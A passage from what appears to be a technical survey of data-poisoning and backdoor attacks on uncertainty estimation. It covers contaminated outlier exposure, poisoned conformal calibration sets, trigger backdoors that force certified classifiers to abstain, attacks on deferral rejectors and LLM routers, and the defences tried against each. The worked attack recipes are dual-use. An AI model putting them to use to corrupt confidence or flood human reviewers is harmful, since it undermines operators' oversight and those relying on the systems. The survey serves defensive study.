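| 50% | 0.983 | 0.987 | 0.850 | 0.912 |
| 90% | 0.956 | 0.981 | 0.746 | 0.880 |
| 95% | 0.922 | 0.975 | 0.719 | 0.846 |

Random contamination is a weak form of poisoning. At 10% contamination, the average score barely changes. This fits the formula, in which an ideal confidence of 0.95 drops only to 0.91 when $\lambda = 0.5$ and familiar images appear in their natural proportions. Even at 50%, standard outlier exposure beat training without it, which scored 0.918 on CIFAR-10 and 0.795 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 detector fell below that baseline only at 90% contamination.

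The size of the drop varied around the average. At 50% contamination on CIFAR-100, AUROC fell from 0.884 to 0.782 for photographs of house numbers, but only from 0.973 to 0.962 for one set of scenes. An attacker who concentrated the poison on one group could presumably do far more harm there than these averages suggest. Fukuda and Aizawa don't report classification accuracy, so the formula is the only evidence that the predicted labels stay the same.

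Their variant replaces $-\ln p$ with the first $t$ terms of its series around $p = 1$:

$$-\ln p \approx \sum_{n=1}^{t} \frac{(1-p)^n}{n}$$

Ordinary outlier exposure pushes hardest on images the model already recognises, because their other classes have tiny probabilities and $-\ln p$ is then very large. Cutting the series short weakens that push. At $t = 20$, a class with probability 0.001 contributes only about 2% of the usual gradient. (The paper prints $n!$ where the series has $n$. The printed version would stop changing after a few terms, yet performance in their experiments depended on whether $t$ was 20 or 50, so the code presumably uses the correct series.)

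This would also weaken a deliberate attack that used easily recognised images, but an attacker could instead choose images the model is less sure of, which would keep more of their effect. The best $t$ also depended on how much of the data was contaminated, which an operator under attack doesn't know.

An attacker could instead remove images from the auxiliary set, which would leave no false or misplaced image to find. If the set contains nothing resembling some kind of object, the model has to generalise from other outliers to reject that object, and it may fail to do so.

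### Detectors that learn from live inputs

Some recent detectors train on whatever arrives after deployment. *LoD* (2025) and *Medix* (2025) both use unlabelled "wild" data and model it as a mixture,

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\, P_{\text{out}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs. The methods have to work out which inputs are which. Anyone who can send inputs to the system can contribute to its training data, so an attacker wouldn't need access to the developer's files.

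Similar detectors can fail without an attacker. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) studies detectors that keep a bank of suspected outliers and add the strangest-looking inputs from each batch to it. When a batch contains no outliers, the detector adds familiar inputs anyway. Inputs like these then look stranger, and the detector adds more of them.

He models the chance that the next addition is wrong as $a + b\rho$, where $\rho$ is the share of the bank that is already wrong. When $b$ is below 1, the bank settles at

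$$\rho^* = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

With $a = 0.045$, that gives 9% wrong entries when $b = 0.5$ and 90% when $b = 0.95$. The measured slopes were about 0.95. In tests where outliers were rare and came in bursts, familiar inputs made up more than 90% of the bank, and AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than with the same detector frozen. This loop does not use the classifier's labels, so measuring the classifier's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

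To fix this, Balachandran judges each addition to the bank against a fixed reference set that live inputs can't alter. This kept wrong entries at or below 11.1% of the bank in his main experiments, and he proves that the protection holds even when an adversary chooses the contaminating inputs. Freezing the whole detector instead is unsafe, because the frozen versions rejected 19.4% of familiar inputs when set to reject 10%.

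The lack of labels also limits how well any correction can work. Familiar data may drift over time, and an attacker can send outliers that look exactly like the drifted data, so no procedure can tell the two apart from the inputs alone. If 5% of inputs are outliers of this sort and the operator tolerates rejecting 10% of familiar ones, a detector can catch at most 69% of the outliers under Balachandran's bound.

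## Poisoning the data that sets conformal prediction sets

Balachandran's protected detector compares new inputs with a fixed reference set, so it is reliable only if that set is. Conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels instead of one, similarly depends on a small labelled dataset, from which it computes a single number. An attacker who can edit that dataset can alter how uncertain the system appears without changing the model.

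### A cut-off from held-out examples

The most common version, split conformal prediction, starts with a finished classifier and a calibration set of labelled examples that the classifier didn't train on. Each calibration example gets a nonconformity score, which is high when the label fits the input badly. A simple choice is one minus the model's probability for that label. The operator picks an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, sorts the $n$ scores and uses the $k$-th smallest as the cut-off, where

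$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

For a new input, the system scores every possible label and returns those whose scores are at or below the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.85 and the model gives three labels probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. Their scores are 0.25, 0.80 and 0.95, so the set contains the first two.

The set contains the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$, provided the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable. Examples are exchangeable if every order of arrival is equally likely, as with independent draws from the same source. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank among all $n+1$ scores. With 99 calibration examples and a 90% target, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, and the true label's score falls at or below it 90 times in 100. The guarantee holds for any model, although a worse model produces larger sets.

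The guarantee can fail without any poisoning if new inputs differ from the calibration data. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated language models on questions they answered alone, then showed them other models' answers. When those answers were unanimously wrong, the share of prediction sets containing the true answer fell from 90% to 73.9%.

In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the chance that the prediction set contains the true label, but in selective prediction it means the share of inputs the system answers. If a system answers only when the set contains exactly one label, and every set contains every label, it has 100% conformal coverage and zero selective coverage.

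Poisoning the calibration set does not change the classifier's weights, so every predicted label stays the same. The attacker needs the same access as one who poisons validation data used for recalibration, but here the poison moves a cut-off instead of the confidence scores.

### Ten scores out of 99

With the same 99 calibration scores and a 90% target, an attacker who replaces ten of the scores can raise or lower the cut-off. The last column shows the prediction set for the three-label input above, assuming the 80th smallest clean score is 0.60.

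| Calibration scores | Cut-off | Coverage | Labels in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90th smallest (0.85) | 90% | First two |
| 10 lowest replaced with huge scores | Attacker's choice | Up to 100% | All three |
| 10 highest replaced with tiny scores | Old 80th smallest (0.60) | 80% | First only |

In the second row, only 89 clean scores remain, so the 90th smallest score, which sets the cut-off, is one the attacker planted. With nine replacements, the cut-off could not rise above the highest clean score. A tenth replacement removes that limit, and the sets become useless even though their coverage is excellent. A system that acts only on single-label sets would defer every case.

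In the third row, the ten tiny scores rank first, so the score that was 80th becomes 90th. The sets shrink and miss the true label at twice the nominal rate, and the system acts more often.

An attacker can plant very high or very low scores with ordinary examples. Mislabeling a clear image produces a very high score. If the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.001, the score is 0.999, and a cut-off at that level admits every label with a probability of at least 0.001. To make the scores very low, the attacker can remove the hardest examples and add easy ones with correct labels, so checking the labels would reveal no errors.

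Checking coverage on other examples from the same poisoned pool wouldn't reveal the attack either, because the prediction sets would cover about 90% of them. Fresh, trusted examples would reveal a fall to 80%, but smaller attacks are harder to distinguish from chance. The 90% guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, and with 99 clean examples, the coverage of any one cut-off typically differs from that average by about 3 percentage points. Replacing the three highest scores lowers coverage to 87%, which is within this normal variation.

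### Adding poison without choosing what to remove

The attacker above chooses which scores to replace. Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, analyse a weaker one, who controls a random share $\delta$ of the calibration examples. Their models predict a number, and the prediction set is an interval that extends from the prediction by the cut-off in both directions. With plenty of data, the poisoned cut-off must lie between the clean quantiles at levels

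$$\frac{1-\alpha-\delta}{1-\delta} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1-\alpha}{1-\delta}$$

For a 90% target and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, this gives the following limits on the interval's length.

| Share of calibration data poisoned | Shortest interval | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| 5% | 3.24 | 3.88 |
| 9% | 3.20 | 5.09 |
| 10% | 3.19 | No limit |

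The longest interval becomes unlimited when the poisoned share reaches $\alpha$, which matches the ten replacements in the worked example. Shortening the interval is much harder. At 10% poison, coverage falls only to about 89%, compared with 80% when the attacker could remove the ten highest scores. Most of the damage in the attack that removes scores therefore comes from deleting hard examples, and an operator can prevent much of it by stopping outsiders from deleting data.

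Zhang and colleagues also examine a correction from earlier work, which runs the method with a miss rate of $\alpha(1-\delta)$ instead of $\alpha$. For 10% poison and 99 scores, the cut-off moves from the 90th smallest score to the 91st. This restores 90% coverage if the attacker replaced ten random scores with tiny ones, but coverage is still only 81% if the attacker replaced the ten highest. The correction also makes it slightly easier to make the prediction sets huge, because nine huge scores are now enough.

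Accidental contamination tends to make a conformal system too cautious. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) studies systems that flag an input when few reference examples look as strange. Outliers in the reference data often make such a system flag too few inputs, so it misses real outliers. Suppose it has 99 reference examples and flags an input only if at most four of them look as strange. An attacker who plants five extreme outliers among them can send anything less extreme without triggering a flag.

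### An attack through the training data

The main published attack on conformal prediction alters training images to enlarge or shrink the prediction sets of chosen inputs, and leaves the calibration set clean. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, assume in their main setting that the attacker doesn't know the victim's model, training procedure or training data. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data and can insert a limited number of altered images into the victim's training set.

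To enlarge them, the attacker looks for poisoned images that maximise

$$\sum_{v} \Big( |C(x_v)| + \mathbb{1}[f(x_v) = y_v] + \mathbb{1}[y_v \in C(x_v)] \Big)$$

where $|C(x_v)|$ is the number of labels in the set for target $x_v$. Each of the other terms is 1 when its condition holds. They reward poison that keeps the predicted label correct and the true label in the set. (On a target that the clean model gets wrong, the first condition favours changing the prediction.)

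The problem has two levels because the classifier $f$ comes from training on the poisoned images. Solving it directly would mean retraining a network for every candidate poison, so Li and colleagues use three shortcuts:

1. They replace the count of labels, which changes in jumps, with a continuous comparison between the target's scores and the calibration scores.
2. They use gradients to estimate which way the altered images would push the substitute's weights, and adjust the pixels until that direction helps the attack.
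3. They optimise against a slightly perturbed copy of the substitute on which the attack works badly, so that the poison also works on a victim that starts from different random weights.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with a 90% coverage target and poison in 0.5% to 8% of the training data. No pixel changed by more than 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. On CIFAR-10 with 2% poison, the attack cut the average size of the prediction sets for the targeted inputs by 46% to 54%, depending on the nonconformity score. With the simple score based on the model's probability, the average fell from 2.0 labels to about 1.1. A system that acts on single-label sets would therefore act on most of the targeted inputs.

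Random noise in the same number of images shrank the prediction sets by less than 32%, but a reduction close to 32% would be surprisingly large for untargeted noise. The targets may have had unusually large sets under the clean model. If so, their sets would tend to shrink after any retraining, and part of the attack's measured effect would come from the choice of targets. A model retrained on clean data from a new random initialization would be a better baseline.

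Li and colleagues measured both coverage and how often the clean and poisoned models predict the same label, which few studies of such attacks do. They describe agreement as high and coverage as similar, but show both only in a chart for one setup on CIFAR-10. They give no accuracy figures for the models, so the size of any change in accuracy is unclear.

The coverage result is consistent with the theory. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, point out that poisoned training data can't break the coverage guarantee as long as the calibration and test data remain exchangeable. The operator computes the cut-off from the poisoned model's scores, so the cut-off adjusts to the poison's effects. An attacker who knows the calibration examples could break the guarantee by making the model behave differently on them than on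 the test data.

The guarantee also applies only to average coverage over all inputs. If a tenth of inputs have 50% coverage and the rest have 94.4%, overall coverage is still 90%. Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use their method to create such gaps between groups.

Li and colleagues also tried three defences from research on ordinary poisoning. One trains on randomly altered copies of the images, another trains on deliberately poisoned images, and the third removes suspicious examples during training. For the simple score, the attack still shrank sets by 34% to 39%, compared with 46% without a defence. For a score designed to resist altered test inputs, one defence roughly halved the effect, from 49% to 24%. They conclude that existing defences are ineffective, which seems slightly too strong given that result.

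### Voting over partitions

Scholten and Günnemann's defence, reliable prediction sets, limits how much any one example can affect the result. The operator divides the training data into separate parts and trains one classifier on each. A label's score depends on how many classifiers vote for it. The operator also divides the calibration data, computes a cut-off from each part, and uses each cut-off to produce a prediction set for the input. The final set contains the labels that appear in enough of these sets.

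A fixed function of each example alone, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, determines which part of the data it joins. Adding or deleting one example therefore changes only one part.

The number of votes a label needs comes from a binomial distribution. With 22 calibration parts and a 90% target, a label must appear in at least 18 of the 22 sets. Each poisoned example can change only one of these sets, so a label that appears in all 22 will stay in the final set despite four poisoned examples, but five could remove it. A label that appears in none would need 18 poisoned examples to enter the final set. The defence therefore protects better against enlarged sets than against missing labels.

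Scholten and Günnemann certify each input's prediction set separately. They compute the share of test images whose sets can't lose a label, or can't gain one, however an attacker adds, deletes or relabels examples within a given budget. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 calibration images.

| Parts | Poisoned examples | Guarantee | Share of sets certified | Average set size |
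|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 calibration | 4 calibration | No label lost | 93% | 0.94 |
| 22 calibration | 15 calibration | No label added | 87% | 0.94 |
| 100 training | 4 training | No label lost | 34% | 3.18 |
| 100 training, 40 calibration | 3 training, 3 calibration | No label lost | 31% | 3.41 |

(The average can be below 1 because an accurate model meets a 90% target even if it returns an empty set for some images.)

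Protecting the calibration data adds little overhead, because the operator keeps a single classifier trained on all the data. Each part of the calibration data needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ examples to fix a cut-off. With 22 parts, that is 198 examples in total for a 90% coverage target and 2,178 for 99%.

Protecting the training data enlarges the prediction sets much more. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each of the 100 classifiers is trained on about 500, and the average set contains more than three labels. A system that acts only on single-label sets would probably defer most inputs, which is what an underconfidence attacker wants. The certificate also covers far fewer poisoned images than the known attack uses. Li and colleagues' smallest poisoning budget, 0.5%, would be about 250 images, but only a third of the sets are certified against four.

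The proof that voting preserves 90% coverage on clean data also seems to have a gap. In outlining it, Scholten and Günnemann treat the 22 votes as independent, but all concern the same input, so the correct label for a difficult input tends to be missing from many sets at once. Needing 18 of 22 votes amounts to using the fifth-strictest cut-off, which would give slightly lower coverage than a typical single set. The effect must have been small in their experiment, where measured coverage was 90.2%.

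Zhang and colleagues describe EnCP, a 2026 successor that also partitions the data and takes a vote to resist a bounded number of poisoned training or calibration examples.

### A deliberately loose cut-off

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, keep one model and one calibration set but loosen the cut-off. The operator assumes that an attacker changed at most $k$ calibration examples, considers the cut-off that would result from every way of undoing up to $k$ changes, and uses the loosest. If the attacker stayed within this limit, one of those ways restores the clean data, so the chosen cut-off is at least as loose as the clean one, which guarantees the promised coverage.

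In the worked example, undoing five replacements could move the cut-off from the 90th smallest score to the 95th. Undoing ten could move it past the 99th, so the operator would have to return every label. Real label attacks are more limited, because relabelling an image can only give it the score of another class. Zargarbashi and colleagues use this limit to get a tighter bound, which a standard optimisation program finds in a few minutes.

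They tested label poisoning on CIFAR-10 with a 90% target. Average set size refers to sets that the defence produces from clean calibration data.

| Labels the attacker may change | Coverage after attack, no defence | Coverage after attack, with defence | Average set size with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 1.62 |

Random label errors do much less harm to coverage, because a wrong label usually has a high score, which loosens the cut-off. To lower coverage, the attacker would instead find images the model misclassifies and replace their labels with the model's predictions, which lowers their scores.

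The 2.5-point fall in coverage from changing one label is larger than the counting argument implies. Zargarbashi and colleagues report calibration sets of 100 to 150 examples, where moving one score should change coverage by about one point at most. The experiment may have used a smaller calibration set, in which case the defence would have smaller drawbacks with calibration sets of the reported size.

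They also certify against small changes to the calibration images, measured by the total change across all pixels. When that total is limited to 0.12, the average set contains 1.84 of the ten labels if the attacker may alter three images and 3.17 if the attacker may alter all of them. When the limit is 0.25 and the attacker may alter all the images, the average set contains 7.32 labels.

This defence protects coverage but can't stop an attacker from enlarging the sets. Planted high scores loosen the cut-off, and the defence loosens it further. As Scholten and Günnemann note, it also covers only attackers who modify existing examples, not those who add or delete them. Their voting method protects against both lost coverage and enlarged sets under all three kinds of change, but it certifies only some inputs.

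Some later work addresses altered test inputs instead of poisoned data. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) builds prediction sets that keep their coverage when test inputs are altered. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) analyses how attacking the calibration examples affects the sets for attacked test inputs.

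### Calibration data from clients and live feedback

Calibration can also be spread across the clients of a federated system, some of which may report false scores. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (2024) has the server summarise each client's scores as a list of numbers and measure how far each list is from its nearest neighbours. The server then keeps only the scores of the clients whose lists are closest to their neighbours. The basic algorithm requires the number of honest clients, but the paper also proposes a way to estimate the number of malicious ones when it is unknown. An honest client with unusual data, such as a hospital with especially difficult patients, could still be mistaken for an attacker.

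Online conformal prediction keeps adjusting the cut-off after deployment. After each input, the system receives a report of whether the prediction set contained the true label. It loosens the cut-off after a miss and tightens it slightly after a hit. The step sizes are chosen so that these changes cancel out when the reported miss rate equals $\alpha$. An attacker therefore needs to falsify only these reports to distort the cut-off.

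If the attacker hides half the misses, the reported miss rate settles at 10% while the true rate is 20%. If the attacker reports a tenth of the hits as misses, the reported rate can't fall below 10% even when every set contains the true label, so the cut-off keeps loosening until there are hardly any real misses. As with a fixed calibration set, false reports at a rate of $\alpha$ are enough to make the sets useless.

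Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, propose two defences for this setting. One uses the cut-off's expected behaviour to filter out suspicious reports, and the other compensates for the corruption. They report better calibration and much smaller prediction sets than standard online methods on real datasets with corrupted feedback.

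## Forcing a certified classifier to abstain

Conformal systems abstain when several labels look plausible. Other systems abstain when they can't rule out tampering, which they check with a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to the input would change the predicted label. The system acts on the label if the proof succeeds and otherwise passes the case to a fallback, such as a human reviewer. This rule can also filter out ordinary mistakes. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) found that correctly classified inputs withstand much larger changes, on average, than misclassified ones.

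Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2023), in *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks*, plant a backdoor that makes certification fail whenever an input contains a trigger. The system then uses its fallback for those inputs, whatever label the model would have given them.

### Why a certificate is not a confidence

In a two-class model whose logit gap is a weighted sum of the pixel values, changing each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ can shrink the gap by at most $\varepsilon W$, where $W$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The certificate therefore holds when the gap is larger than $\varepsilon W$.

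Suppose the gap is 2.0, which gives a confidence of 0.88. With $W = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the gap can shrink by up to 1.0, so the certificate holds. If $W$ rises to 150, the gap can shrink by up to 3.0 and the certificate fails, although the confidence is still 0.88. A perfectly calibrated model could therefore abstain on every input. Multiplying all the logits by the same factor scales both the gap and $W$, so changing only the temperature does not affect the certificate.

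For a deep network, the certifier computes a lower and an upper bound on each logit over the allowed changes. The certificate holds if the predicted class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound. The bounds are usually loose, so the certificate also fails for some inputs even though no allowed change could flip their labels.

### A loss that breaks the proof

In the direct attack, the attacker controls the training procedure, for instance as a supplier of a carmaker's sign-recognition system. The training objective adds three losses, each with its own weight. The first is cross-entropy on clean images, which keeps accuracy high. The second trains the model to have wide margins on clean images, so that their certificates still hold. The third applies to images with the trigger:

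$$L_{\text{trigger}} = \max\left(0,\ \min_{i \ne y}\left(\underline{o}_y - \overline{o}_i\right)\right)$$

Here $\underline{o}_y$ is the lower bound on the true class's logit and $\overline{o}_i$ is the upper bound on a rival's. If the true class's lower bound is 3.0 and the closest rival's upper bound is 2.5, the loss is 0.5. Training reduces the loss until the two bounds meet, after which the loss stays at zero.

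### Random labels on one image in a hundred

The indirect attack only adds training data. The attacker copies some clean images, stamps the trigger on them and gives each a random label. An ideal model would give every class the same probability on such images, which leaves no margin for a certificate.

Lorenz and colleagues tested both attacks on MNIST digits, using a white 4-by-4-pixel patch in the corner as the trigger. For the indirect attack, they added poisoned images equal to 1% of the training set. They trained models in three ways: standard, adversarial (which includes deliberately altered images) and provable (which trains on the certifier's bounds). The table shows how often the system would abstain at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, about 5 brightness levels out of 255. The accuracy figures are averages over models trained for different values of $\varepsilon$.

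| Attack | Training | Abstention, no trigger | Abstention, trigger | Accuracy, no trigger | Accuracy, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 12.5% | 11.7% | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| None | Adversarial | 7.9% | 7.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| None | Provable | 2.7% | 2.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Poisoned data | Standard | 13.4% | 84.4% | 98.4% | 29.3% |
| Poisoned data | Adversarial | 8.5% | 84.3% | 98.7% | 30.9% |
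| Poisoned data | Provable | 2.8% | 66.2% | 98.8% | 8.8% |
| Changed loss | Attacker's own | 2.9% | 85.4% | 98.6% | 46.9% |

An operator who tests the model on clean images would see almost nothing unusual in its accuracy or abstention rate. In a separate test with standard training, 0.5% poison raised abstention on triggered images to 91%, and 1% raised it to 96.5%. The table gives 84.4% for what seems to be the same 1% setting, so results apparently vary by ten points or more between runs.

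According to the abstract, poisoning 1% of the training data can make the model unavailable for up to 100% of inputs. That figure comes from larger values of $\varepsilon$, where the unattacked models already abstained on at least 65% of inputs. On MNIST, 1% poison raised the abstention rate by at most about 85 percentage points, in the separate test with standard training at $\varepsilon = 0.02$.

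The attack also worked on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. With provable training and $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the clean model abstained on 17% of images, while the poisoned model abstained on 18% without the trigger and 59% with it. The other two kinds of training were already poor choices for a certified system, since their clean models abstained on 53% and 38% of images. Certifiers also perform poorly on larger networks. For a network with six convolutional layers, the attack raised abstention from 50% to 68% at $\varepsilon = 0.003$, but few operators would deploy a system that defers half its ordinary cases. The evidence that the attack matters in practice is therefore limited to small networks.

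### Whether the label survives

Most of these attacks do change the predicted label on triggered images. Lorenz and colleagues consider this unimportant because the victim doesn't know the trigger and can't test for it. But they also ran a version of the direct attack with a fourth loss term that trains the model to label triggered images correctly. The table compares how often the system abstains on triggered images.

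| $\varepsilon$ | Clean model, provable training | Changed loss | Changed loss, label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8% | 38.5% | 4.3% |
| 0.03 | 3.5% | 83.0% | 92.2% |
| 0.05 | 5.2% | 79.5% | 100% |
| Average accuracy | 98.8% | 46.9% | 98.6% |

The clean and attacked models have error rates of 1.2% and 1.4%, so they can disagree on at most 2.6% of triggered images. This is much better evidence of label agreement than there is for the federated and language-model attacks.

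Preserving the label strengthens the attack at the two larger values of $\varepsilon$. A likely reason is that the trigger loss is also zero when the model firmly predicts a wrong label. The certificate then holds for that label, and the system acts on it instead of abstaining. The fourth term prevents this. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, preserving the label conflicts with forcing abstention, because such small changes are unlikely to alter the prediction of a model that clearly favours the right label.

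Certified wrong answers also explain the oddest result for poisoned data, which is that the system abstained on only 6.4% of triggered images after provable training at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Lorenz and colleagues treat this as an exception to the attack's success, and suggest that this kind of training tends to produce wide margins even when the labels are meaningless. But accuracy on triggered images averaged 8.8% across these models, so most of the certified answers were probably wrong. In a car, a certified wrong answer would be worse than handing control to the driver unnecessarily.

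An attacker who can only poison the data could try to preserve the predicted label by using the same mix as the data-only language-model backdoor, with a tenth of the labels correct and the rest random. With ten classes, an ideal model would assign a probability of 0.19 to the correct class and 0.09 to each of the others. The logit gap would be only 0.75, which a certifier could easily fail to protect. Lorenz and colleagues don't test this.

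They did test three defences designed for ordinary backdoors:

- Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean data. Removing 75% of the neurons in one layer still left the system abstaining on 62% of triggered images, compared with 9% of clean ones.
- Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that sends every input to one label. It found nothing, since the attack has no target label.
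- Trojan network detection looks for an input that raises some logits much more than others. It also failed, because the logits all changed by similar amounts.

### Breaking certificates without access to training

*Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* shows that an attacker can also make certificates fail by altering inputs after training. In the linear example with $W = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the gap of 2.0 can shrink by at most 1.5, so the certificate holds. An attacker who makes the largest allowed change lowers the gap to 0.5. The label stays the same, but a second change of that size could flip it, so the certificate fails. Only inputs that start with a gap above 3.0 would be safe from this attack.

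Faults in the certifier can have the opposite effect, making the system act where it should have abstained. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues wrongly accepted any output whose logits were all equal. An attacker who knows the model's weights can search for an input that produces such an output.

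### From 200 reviews a day to 3,000

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day and defers 2% of them to human reviewers. If an attack raises that to 30%, daily reviews rise from 200 to 3,000. At five minutes each, the reviews take 250 hours instead of 17, which is full-time work for about 31 people instead of two.

A backdoor adds at most one review per triggered case. If the trigger causes abstention 92% of the time, about 3,100 of the 10,000 cases must carry it. The attack therefore suits settings where one action can put the trigger in many inputs. Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store that scans submissions for malware with a model trained on public datasets. An attacker who has poisoned those datasets could hide the trigger in a code library that many apps use. One sticker on a road sign would affect every passing car of the same model.

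If the review team can handle 300 cases a day, 2,700 remain after the first day, which is nine more days' work. The 200 cases that would have needed review anyway are now spread among 3,000, so a team that picks cases at random would reach about 20 of them on the first day. The operator could drop the certificate requirement to clear the queue, but the system would then accept inputs that someone had altered to change the label.

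The fallback need not be human. Lorenz and colleagues divide fallbacks into those that give a worse answer, such as a simpler and more robust model, and those that cost more or refuse to act. For an abstention rate $a$, they write the average accuracy (or another measure of usefulness) and the average cost as

$$u = (1-a)\,u_{\text{model}} + a\,u_{\text{fallback}}, \qquad c = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}$$

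If the main model is 98% accurate and the fallback 80%, raising the abstention rate $a$ from 0.02 to 0.30 lowers overall accuracy from 97.6% to 92.6%. If the fallback is a human, who takes roughly a thousand times as long as a model, the same rise makes the average case take about 14 times as long.

These formulas hold the fallback's quality constant, but reviewers may make more mistakes as they tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models an expert whose accuracy first improves with practice and then declines as the workload builds up. Its curves come from psychological principles and a simulation, so they don't show how fast real reviewers would decline. If accuracy fell from 95% at 200 reviews a day to 85% at 3,000, review errors would rise from 10 a day to 450. Even at a steady 95%, reviewers would make 140 errors on the 2,800 extra cases, while a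 classifier that is right 98.6% of the time would make about 39.

The same concern applies to other attacks that lower confidence, such as the federated one that raised needless heartbeat checks from 1,647 to 8,465. An attacker who floods reviewers may also cause the system to defer too little. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats expert capacity as limited, so the cost of deferring depends on the current load. A system that accounts for this should defer less as the queue grows. In the earlier worked example, a deferral cost of 0.2 gave a confidence threshold of 0.8. If a long queue raises the cost to 0.35, the threshold falls to 0.65, and the system answers the 200 doubtful inputs itself, including the 60 it gets wrong.

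### A second model that decides who answers

In learned deferral, a trained model replaces the fixed threshold. One-stage methods train the classifier and the deferral rule together. In two-stage methods, the classifier and the experts stay fixed, and a second model, the rejector, learns from past cases which of them should handle each input. With one human expert and a consultation cost of $\beta$, the best rule is to defer when

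$$P(\text{classifier wrong} \mid x) > P(\text{human wrong} \mid x) + \beta$$

If the human is wrong 5% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.02, the system should defer inputs on which the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and keep those on which it is wrong 5% of the time. Under this rule, the system can keep a doubtful input if the human would do no better.

In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) attack the rejector by making small changes to inputs after training, without tampering with the training itself. Their untargeted attack sends a query anywhere but to the best choice. Their targeted attack sends it to a chosen expert, who might be working with the attacker and charging per query. They assume that the changes affect only the rejector, so the classifier and the experts still give the same answers. The table shows the whole system's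 accuracy on CIFAR-100 with three simulated experts, each of whom knew certain classes, though the third knew only a few.

| Rejector | No attack | Untargeted | Towards expert 1 | Towards expert 2 | Towards weak expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing method | 72.8% | 17.2% | 54.4% | 45.4% | 13.4% |
| SARD, their defence | 67.0% | 49.8% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 64.8% |

SARD trains the rejector to keep its scores stable when the input changes slightly. It lowers accuracy on clean images by 5.8 points here, but barely reduces performance in the tests on house prices and object detection. The main results give accuracy or prediction error, not the share of queries each expert received, so they don't show how much extra work a human would face.

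Language-model services face a similar attack when a router chooses between a cheap model and an expensive one. *RerouteGuard* (2026) reports that altered prompts pushed queries to the expensive model with a success rate close to 90% on two of the four routers it tested. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) describes an attack on cascades, which try a cheap model first and stop if its answer seems reliable enough. Both attacks use optimised prompts, so they act on inputs supplied after training.

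No published attack seems to poison the training of a learned deferral system, but the rule above suggests that such an attack could take little data. In the example, the classifier's error rate of 5% is only 2 percentage points below the level at which the system should defer. If an attacker marks just over 2% of the classifier's correct answers as wrong in the rejector's training records, an ideal rejector will defer every input of that kind. The classifier's predicted labels stay the same because the attack doesn't change the classifier. By falsifying records for certain people only, an attacker could single them out for review, as the dishonest lender does by lowering confidence.

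A real rejector trained on few records might miss a 2-point difference, so the attacker would probably have to falsify more of them. But the records may be easier to reach than the classifier's training data. The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* keeps learning from the human feedback it gets when it defers, so a dishonest reviewer could supply false records directly. SARD would not help against this, because its loss takes the costs of each choice from the same records.

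## How the cases compare, and what calibration checks can catch

The seven kinds of attack differ in what the attacker must control, which inputs they affect, and how strong the evidence is that predicted labels stay the same.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Effect on the score | Inputs affected | Evidence on labels | Use of the score tested | Defences tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
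| Flipped labels (Khan and Misri; Penso) | Training or validation labels | Usually lowers it | All | 10% training flips change 8.1% of predictions, against 9.5% between clean models; temperature scaling on flipped validation labels changes none | None | A temperature corrected for the flip rate |
| Wrong training temperature (Lee and colleagues) | Training on some clients | Raises or lowers it | All | Average accuracy changes by less than 2 points | Review of heartbeats, object detection, text generation | Robust aggregation, recalibration |
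| Mirage (Rabanser and colleagues) | Data, loss and threshold | Lowers it | A chosen group | Accuracy changes by less than 0.2 points, overall and in the group | Abstention, judged from the scores alone | A calibration audit |
| Language-model backdoor (Zeng, Jin and colleagues) | Fine-tuning data and loss | Lowers it | Inputs with a trigger | Accuracy changes by up to 14.8 points | Entropy, size of answer sets | Clean fine-tuning, input filtering, pruning |
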